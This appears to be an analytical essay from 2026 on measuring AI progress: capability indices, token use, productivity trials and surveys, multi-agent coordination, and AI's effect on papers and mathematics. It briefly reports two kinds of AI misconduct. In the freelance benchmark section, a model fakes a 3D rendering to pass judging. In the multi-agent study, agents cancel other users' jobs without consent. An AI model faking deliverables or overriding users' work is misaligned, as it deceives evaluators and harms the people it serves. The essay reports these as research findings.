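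Use would keep growing during a shortage, but its growth would depend more on how fast the hardware grows. For tokens to keep growing 10-fold a year while hardware grows 3.4-fold, the hardware needed per token would have to fall by about two-thirds every year. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models while companies reserve the largest for valuable work such as programming.

### What the models can do

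Progress in AI capability has sped up at least once. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to two groups of models that set records on its capabilities index. The line for ten models without long reasoning, released between March 2023 and February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The line for thirteen reasoning models, released from September 2024 onwards, rises by 14 points a year. When the second line begins, it is already almost 5 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

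Since then the pace has been steady. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a record of about 166 points in mid-September. The best model at that time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166. The index therefore shows that progress sped up once, with no sign that it is still speeding up. A change over a few months would be hard to spot, because the uncertainty in a leading model's score spans about 6 points, or nearly half a year of progress.

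An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the step at 90 per cent instead of 133 per cent and dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The same analysis found a step of only 40 per cent, in October 2024, on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The 40 per cent figure is the better guide to how much proportional growth sped up because the time horizon, unlike the index, has a true zero, though the time horizon covers mainly software tasks.

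The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do work that people would pay for. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, AI agents receive real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

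Whether progress sped up between these two periods depends on how we measure it.

| Measure of progress per month | October 2025 to June 2026 | June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Growth of the success rate | 26% | 21% |
| Growth of the odds of success | 28% | 30% |

Progress tripled when measured in percentage points. The success rate's proportional growth slowed slightly, as it must when a score approaches 100 per cent. The odds, meaning successes divided by failures, have no such ceiling and grew at about the same pace throughout. Three scores are too few to choose between these descriptions.

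Part of the improvement came from better tools around the models. In the newer tests, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. This set-up measures what AI can do with a lot of help and time, which is more than most users get from it. Judging was also difficult. GPT-5.5 faked one rendering of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and checking its shape.

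Another approach, which Epoch AI proposed in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, is to choose tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly test how well AI does them. Epoch AI's later *Our latest work* reports such a test from November 2026, in which people graded six models by hand on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and operations. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

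Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on the capabilities index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

This result is compatible with 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, because a freelance project comes with written instructions and ends with a product the client can inspect, while an employee's task often depends on knowing what colleagues have already tried and which results they would care about. Epoch AI's test covers only one small organisation with high standards, so we can't infer from it how often AI would pass elsewhere. But it shows why a benchmark score is a poor measure of finished work. If a report is 82 per cent as good as it needs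 to be, a person still has to find and fix its faults, which may take minutes or most of a day.

### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

Many components are growing several-fold, but most of them overlap, so multiplying their growth factors together would count the same progress more than once.

Hardware and cost overlap because chips that give more performance per dollar raise the computing power that companies can buy and also reduce the cost of each result. There are two correct ways to calculate how much more work of fixed difficulty each year's new chips can do. We can multiply the growth of spending by the fall in cost, or we can multiply the growth of computing power by the gain from everything except cheaper hardware:

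spending × fall in cost = 1.7 × 13 = 22-fold

computing power × remaining gain = 2.5 × (13 ÷ 1.49) = 22-fold

Multiplying 2.5 by 13 gives 33-fold, but this counts the 49 per cent improvement in chips twice. Dividing by 1.49 corrects for this and gives about 22-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold estimate also counts chip improvements twice, and the same correction reduces it to about 17-fold. Even 22-fold may be too high, because falling prices can reflect thinner profit margins as well as better software. Replacing the 13 with the 3-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms gives 7.5-fold.

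The fall in cost and the growth in capability also overlap. When researchers find a more efficient way to train or run a model, a company can use it to offer the same performance for less money, better performance for the same money, or some of each. Multiplying the 13-fold fall in cost by the growth in time horizons would therefore count the same efficiency gains twice.

Token use already reflects growth in the hardware that produces the tokens, so to get the growth in work we only have to divide the growth in tokens by the growth in tokens per task. If Google's tokens grow 6.7-fold in a year and the average task takes twice as many tokens, the number of tasks grows 3.3-fold. If better models need only half as many tokens per task, it grows 13-fold. The fall in the cost of a result doesn't show which of these is happening, because a task becomes cheaper either when it takes fewer tokens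 or when each token costs less, and only the first means that a token does more work.

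## How much does AI add to people's work?

Most people who use AI at work give it part of a task and do the rest themselves. To measure this joint work, write H for the result a person gets alone, A for the result AI gets alone, and J for the result they get together. Then

gain over people = J − H

gain over the better of the two = J − max(H, A)

A person working with an AI system can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 70 out of 100 scans correctly and an AI system reads 85 correctly. When the radiologist works with the system, she corrects 5 of its 15 mistakes but overrules 10 of its 85 right answers, so together they read 80 correctly. That is 10 more than the radiologist alone and 5 fewer than the AI alone.

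The gain over people working alone measures how much AI has raised what people can do. The gain over the better of the person or the AI alone shows whether the person still improves the result. In the example, the hospital could get more scans right and free up the radiologist's time by letting the AI read alone, but it may still want to keep her involved if the 5 mistakes she catches are the dangerous ones.

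### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Both studies use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary).

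| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Gain over people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Gain over the better of person or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The fall from 0.64 to 0.53 is not good evidence that AI has become less helpful, because the margins of error overlap and the two studies cover almost entirely different experiments. But there is no sign that the gain grew as AI improved.

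The comparison with AI alone rests on less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in 2026 came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Those experiments may be unusual. Results also varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any one job. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe models that are no longer the best available, and they checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

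How much AI adds depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In research from 2024, people working with AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In research from 2026, people improved most when the AI was better than they were. These findings are compatible, because a person working with a much better AI can improve a lot and still do worse than the AI would alone. People working with AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers did not test whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

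We can't convert g into a growth rate without knowing how much people's performance varies. If a task takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations saves about 11 minutes, or 18 per cent. If the standard deviation is 5 minutes, the same gain saves less than 3 minutes, or 4 per cent.

### Trials that measured time and finished work

METR tested whether AI made programmers faster at their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers it recruited had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut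 the time by 20 per cent.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The table shows the results of the first trial and the follow-up, converted into work done per hour.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
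| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these results suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One left out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

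A trial can greatly understate AI's effect if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and three that take 20 hours each without it but 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 130 hours to 76, a saving of 42 per cent. If the developer enters only the first seven tasks in the trial, the measured saving is zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with assumptions that deliberately favour a high speed-up, and estimates a speed-up of 20 per cent.

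Larger field studies found gains even with early tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at large companies. Developers with access to a coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour. In both studies, less experienced workers gained most, which may help explain why the experienced developers METR studied in early 2025 did so badly.

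AI can also take a colleague's place. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. Once someone had AI, adding a colleague hardly improved the average score. But this was a one-day exercise, and colleagues can do more for each other over a year.

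Counts of finished work can overstate how much AI adds, a problem that timed trials largely avoid. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would build less, or build something different, so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand overstates what AI saves them. Someone who now writes 100 small scripts a month might have written only 10 without AI. The other 90 have some value, but not enough to justify writing them by hand.

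### What workers say

Surveys reach many more people than trials do, but they depend on people judging their own work. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80).

In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had multiplied the value of their work. On average, they said 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If they exaggerated as much as the developers did, the true figures for the first two dates would be about 0.9 and 1.3. Their answers imply growth of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second. Exaggerating by the same factor at each date would not affect these rates, but the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a guess.

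In an OpenAI survey, 251 scientists said that ChatGPT roughly doubled their speed on research tasks, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026). About 45 per cent had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The scientists had signed up for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

Results are more mixed among workers in general. In July 2026 Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and keeping records. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 per cent said AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. People reported saving time in 37 per cent of cases where AI helped with part of a task, and in 53 per cent of cases where it did most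 or all of the task. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

Workers used 66 per cent of AI output with only minor edits or none. This does not necessarily mean that the output was good. Epoch AI found no consistent link between the amount of editing and the time saved. Careful checking can take a long time even when it leads to no changes.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes another survey, which tried to measure that extra work. The 6,000 digital workers surveyed in three countries said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent more than six hours (6.4, according to HR Daily Advisor) giving it information, checking its answers and fixing mistakes, which the researchers call "botsitting". If they left this time out when they estimated their savings, their net saving was about 4.6 hours. The AI company Glean sponsors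 the institute that ran the survey.

### An estimate for the whole workforce

To estimate how much time AI frees across a workforce, we can multiply four factors:

share of all working time saved = u × h × (t − c)

Here u is the share of workers who use AI, and h is the share of their working hours spent on tasks where they use it. On those tasks, t is the proportion of time that AI saves before checking, and c is the proportion that checking and correction take back.

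The polling company Gallup tracks the first factor for American employees. The table combines Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* with three earlier reports: *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, and Andy Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

| Use AI at work | 2023 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 21% | 40% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
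| A few times a week or more | 11% | 19% | 23% | 30% | 32% |
| Daily | – | 8% | 10% | 15% | 16% |

For a central estimate, take the 32 per cent who use AI at least a few times a week. Nobody has measured h well. HR Daily Advisor reports that botsitting took up 37 per cent of the digital workers' time with AI tools, which implies about 17 hours a week with those tools, or more than 40 per cent of a 40-hour week. Digital workers probably use AI more than most regular users do, so assume a quarter. Assume also that AI cuts the time for those tasks by 40 per cent before checking. If checking takes back the same proportion of the gain as in the survey of digital workers (6.4 hours out of 11), c is 23 per cent. Then

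0.32 × 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.23) = 0.0136, or 1.4 per cent

This is about 33 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone, including people who never use AI. The net time saving of 17 per cent on the affected tasks would raise work per hour on those tasks by 20 per cent, which is between the gains for customer-support agents and for developers in the large field studies. The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

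| Factor | Central value | Less favourable value | Result | More favourable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using AI (u) | 32% | 16% | 0.7% | 53% | 2.3% |
| Share of their hours affected (h) | 25% | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Time saved before checking (t) | 40% | 25% | 0.2% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Time spent checking (c) | 23% | 40% | 0% | 10% | 2.4% |

AI wastes 0.2 per cent of working time with all four unfavourable values and saves 13 per cent with all four favourable ones. The result is most sensitive to t. Raising t by a tenth, from 40 to 44 per cent, raises the result by almost a quarter, because checking uses up more than half of the gain. Raising u or h by a tenth raises the result by only a tenth.

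The Epoch AI and Ipsos survey suggests a lower figure. If AI shortened 37 per cent of tasks by 40 per cent, lengthened one in six by 40 per cent and left the rest unchanged, the average net time saving would be 8 per cent instead of 17. The saving for the whole workforce would then be 0.6 per cent.

The favourable value of u is probably too high, because it is calculated as if people who use AI a few times a year used it for as much of their work as daily users do. If daily users instead use AI for 40 per cent of their hours, those who use it a few times a week for 10 per cent, and occasional users for 1 per cent, weighting these figures by Gallup's shares gives 8.2 per cent of all working hours. This is close to the 8 per cent in the central estimate.

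AI's contribution to growth depends on how much the saving from it changes from one year to the next. In the third quarter of 2025, 23 per cent of employees used AI at least a few times a week. If the other factors stayed the same, the saving rose from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent in a year, which would add about 0.4 percentage points to the growth of human thinking. If the share of hours affected had also doubled, from 12.5 to 25 per cent, AI would add about 0.9 points. Without computers or AI, human thinking was already growing at roughly 3 per cent a year.

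Growth in regular use may be slowing. The share of employees who used AI at least a few times a week rose by 58 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but by 39 per cent in the year to the third. Rounding and sampling errors make such comparisons rough. Even if the number of users stops growing, each may use AI for more of their work. Gallup's figures for how often people use AI would only partly show that increase.

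The formula leaves out work that people would not have done without AI. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* describes an earlier Epoch AI and Ipsos survey in which 21 per cent of people who used AI for work said it had led them to take on new tasks. Time savings can also overlap with estimates of machine work. If a model drafts a report that would have taken an analyst two hours, we can count those hours as machine work or as a gain in the analyst's productivity, but not both.

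### Where the saved time goes

Saved time raises throughput only if people use it for more thinking. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most say their mental effort has not changed. According to Okaz's account of the same survey, *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم*, 52 per cent of frequent users spend less time gathering information, but 21 per cent spend more time checking and correcting output. More than a third say their employer now expects them to do more.

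Srugim's *הרבה יותר עבודה מבעבר*, an article in Hebrew, describes research by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, who followed about 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months. Workers who used AI took on more tasks, including some that might otherwise have justified hiring someone, and often worked longer hours without being told to. Their throughput rose, but some of the rise came from the extra hours. For example, if someone completes 20 per cent more tasks in 10 per cent more hours, the number of tasks completed per hour has risen by only 9 per cent.

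In other cases, the extra work piles up at the next stage. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the testing of AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science. AI can still be helping when the backlog of untested ideas grows. If a laboratory used to propose and test ten hypotheses a year, and now proposes 15 and tests 12, its backlog grows by three a year even though it tests more than before. But the 50 per cent rise in hypotheses proposed greatly overstates its progress, because testing has risen by only 20 per cent.

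Software teams have a similar problem. *Balancing AI tensions*, from the software research programme DORA, reports that engineers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. Teams that use more AI deliver more software, but it is less stable. When one person's faster work creates repairs for someone else, adding up people's own estimates of the time they saved overstates the total.

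### Similar ideas

If many people ask similar models for ideas, they may get similar answers. Suppose that 100 scientists each propose 10 ideas with no overlap, 1,000 in total. With AI, each proposes 15, but 40 per cent of the 1,500 are duplicates. That leaves 900 distinct ideas, 10 per cent fewer than before, although the scientists made 50 per cent more proposals.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative than stories written without AI, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

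Science shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares researchers who use AI with those who do not. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) quotes the published results. AI users publish about three times as many papers, but AI adoption goes with a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. More productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in papers. The narrowing is small next to that difference, so even if AI fully caused both, the extra papers could easily outweigh the lost variety, unless most of them add little.

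### Do people lose skills?

AI could raise people's output today but reduce what they can do without it later. In a survey for *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 39 per cent of American chatbot users felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, though this doesn't show that their skills had declined.

Experiments with learners give stronger evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, cites an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who had AI help were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Among those with AI help, developers who asked for explanations learned more than those who had AI write the code.

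In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand school pupils practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but scored 17 per cent lower than them once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

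Experts may lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall.

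In the customer-support study, by contrast, agents seem to have learned from the AI system's advice. When the system failed unexpectedly, agents who had been using it still handled customers' text chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The system made suggestions based on the habits of the best agents, but agents still had to answer customers themselves. Skill loss therefore seems to depend on whether people keep practising the difficult part of the task.

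Even slow skill loss would matter over a generation. Schooling has raised skill by about 0.8 per cent a year. If AI raised output per hour by 15 per cent once but also stopped that growth, the forgone growth would cancel the gain after about 17 years.

### When everyone has an agent

Agents that each serve one person well can still interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. The study tested up to five leading models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. No scenario allowed every user to get everything they wanted.

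In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers gave their agents jobs to run overnight, but the token budget was too small for all the jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of its completed jobs, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
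| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger groups left more of their agents idle. As groups grew from 4 users to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents also spent tokens on jobs they never finished, so a token count would have included work that helped nobody. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, but groups in which this happened usually scored higher.

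The gap was about as large for group orders and bookings, where the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. It was smaller in the other two settings. In the software queue, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 92 per cent. At the clinic, agents had to move routine appointments to make room for urgent ones. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 85 per cent. Lack of information explains only part of this difference, because in 80 per cent of the team's failures at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

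Better instructions improved the results. The Opus 5 clinic teams succeeded in 95 per cent of all cases when given firmer rules about booking urgent patients and acting on what other callers said, compared with 84 per cent for a coordinator without those rules. For the shared budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Groups of 4 and 8 users then did better than the coordinator, but groups of 16 did not.

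## Are discoveries coming faster?

To tell whether discoveries are coming faster, we need a rule for counting them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open mathematical problems. One paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. Under the hypothesis, the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the centre line of a strip, and the paper proved that none lie in the outer quarter. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with the help of the model Claude. We could count these as two discoveries, because each was new when it appeared, or as one, because the second contains the first.

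Some discoveries are never counted. Bessis (2026) says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that his best theorem exists only as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. Announcing it removed other people's incentive to write it up.

### Papers and patents

The number of papers can rise without any new knowledge. Scientists can split one finding into several articles, and OpenAI published nearly two papers for each problem. Some papers have no value. SciTechDaily's *Global Study Exposes Massive Fraud in Mathematics Publishing* describes an investigation for the German Mathematical Society and the International Mathematical Union. The investigation found that "megajournals", which print almost anything for a fee, publish more mathematics articles a year than all reputable open-access journals combined. Brokers also sell ready-made articles and citations.

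Still, papers provide the longest record of scientific output. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases to estimate how fast the total number of publications to date had grown.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

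Growth in the number of papers sped up during the Industrial Revolution, slowed through two depressions and two world wars, and then recovered. Since 1952 the number has grown exponentially at a steady rate, slightly below that of the mid-19th century, so the acceleration did not last.

Bornmann and Mutz got a different result in an earlier study, also called *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), which counted the works that modern papers cite. On that measure, science grew by 0.28 per cent a year until the 1750s, 3.1 per cent until the late 1920s and 9.35 per cent until 2002, which looks like a strong acceleration. But scientists seldom cite very old work, so the method undercounts early science. It also shows output falling by a quarter every year after 2002, because recent papers had not yet had time to collect citations.

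Growth in patent filings has slowed from about 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2018 to about 2 per cent a year since. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 1.4 million applications worldwide in 2000, 3.3 million in 2018 and 3.7 million in 2024. Neither growth rate is a good guide to invention, because much of the earlier growth came from China, where local governments paid people to file. The amount of code produced is a similarly poor measure, as the disagreement over Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code showed.

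### Does knowledge double every few hours?

Many articles say that human knowledge now doubles every year, or will soon double every 12 hours. They usually credit the American designer Buckminster Fuller and his book *Critical Path* (1981) with a "knowledge doubling curve". On this curve, knowledge doubled about once a century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War.

Other people later gave much shorter doubling times. In 2006 an IBM white paper projected that the world's "information base" would double every 11 hours by 2010. A widely copied 2013 article on the website Industry Tap then presented Fuller's curve alongside a 12-hour figure, which it credited to IBM, as if both described the same thing. In 2011 the physician Peter Densen projected that medical knowledge would double every 73 days by 2020.

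No data support any of these figures. Publications doubled every 12.6 years in the mid-19th century, when Fuller's curve shows knowledge doubling once a century. Bornmann and colleagues found that life-science publications have doubled about every 14.8 years since the Second World War, 74 times as long as Densen's projected doubling time. Even the world's stored information, which includes films and duplicate files, took more than three years to double between 1986 and 2007, whereas doubling every 12 hours would increase it a thousandfold in five days.

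### What AI has done to scientific papers

Scientists who write with AI publish more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had a language model rewrite old abstracts, noted which words it used more often, and looked for the same pattern in new ones. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first paper that showed the pattern. Relative to similar non-adopters, adopters' output rose by 36 per cent in a repository for physics, mathematics and computing, 53 per cent in one for biology and 60 per cent in one for the social sciences.

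AI may not have caused all of this increase. The method can detect adopters only when they post a paper, so it tends to date adoption to a productive period. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers, found more AI-modified text in papers by authors who post preprints often. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect.

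The gains suggest that AI sped up writing more than research. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43 and 89 per cent, depending on the repository, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24 and 46 per cent. Writing in English takes the first group longer, so they had more time to save.

Even a large gain of this kind would barely change the long-run trend. If every scientist had suddenly started publishing 36 per cent more papers, the growth rate of the cumulative number of publications would have risen from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent and then gradually fallen back.

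AI has also made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers in more complex prose were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. These results do not mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, and *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which examined 69,209 health informatics articles, concluded that AI assistance is not simply a sign of weaker work. But editors now have more papers to judge and can rely less on the quality of the writing when judging them.

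Evidence on the range of topics is mixed. Hao and colleagues found a slight narrowing, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters' reading became broader. Adopters were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and less famous.

Whole fields have hardly changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It measured diversity by how little the technical terms in pairs of papers overlapped. Diversity stayed flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell at an almost constant rate, starting years before ChatGPT, as researchers crowded into deep learning.

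Most of the apparent decline in biology and medicine disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' roles, which journals had begun to standardise. The decline had seemed to steepen after 2022, as critics of AI had feared. Most other trends in the study continued unchanged. Its data stop in 2025, before the strongest research agents appeared, so it can't show their effects.

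### Have papers become less disruptive?

Papers could multiply while important discoveries do not. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. The index approaches 1 if the paper makes earlier work obsolete, because later papers cite it alone, and −1 if it builds on earlier work, because they cite both. Between 1945 and 2010 the average index fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field of science.

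Critics blame much of this fall on the data. Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1, because B and R are then zero. Many old papers have no recorded references only because the database is incomplete. When Holst and colleagues excluded such papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that a meaningful decline remains after they adjust for the problem.

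Longer reference lists also lower the index. Suppose 10 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 70 cite only its references. The index is −0.1. If the paper had listed more references, five of the first 10 might also have cited one of the added references, and another 30 papers would have been counted because they cited only those. The index would then be −0.15, although the paper's findings were the same. Reference lists have grown in all five fields that Bekkerman and colleagues studied.

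Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant from year to year. If that is right, average disruptiveness fell because publications grew by 5 per cent a year, with nearly all of the growth in ordinary papers, while the number of breakthroughs stayed about the same.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, the recent change is large enough to be clear despite such disputes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

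A yearly rate of 64 is 16 times that record and at least 70 times the earlier average, which was less than one a year. Ranking by mentions may make the past look slower than it was, because people tend to stop discussing a problem once it is solved. But even if the analysis missed nine out of ten earlier solutions, the rate would have risen sevenfold.

The website ProofAtlas ranked its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) differently, by having language models compare pairs of problems and pick the more important one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release alone contained proofs for 90 of the 500.

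djbinder found no support for sceptics' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. The sceptics reasoned that a computer can search through many cases, and a single counterexample can disprove a conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in OpenAI's release.

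The count from that release also depends heavily on definitions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it tried. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 problems, or 34 per cent.

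Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

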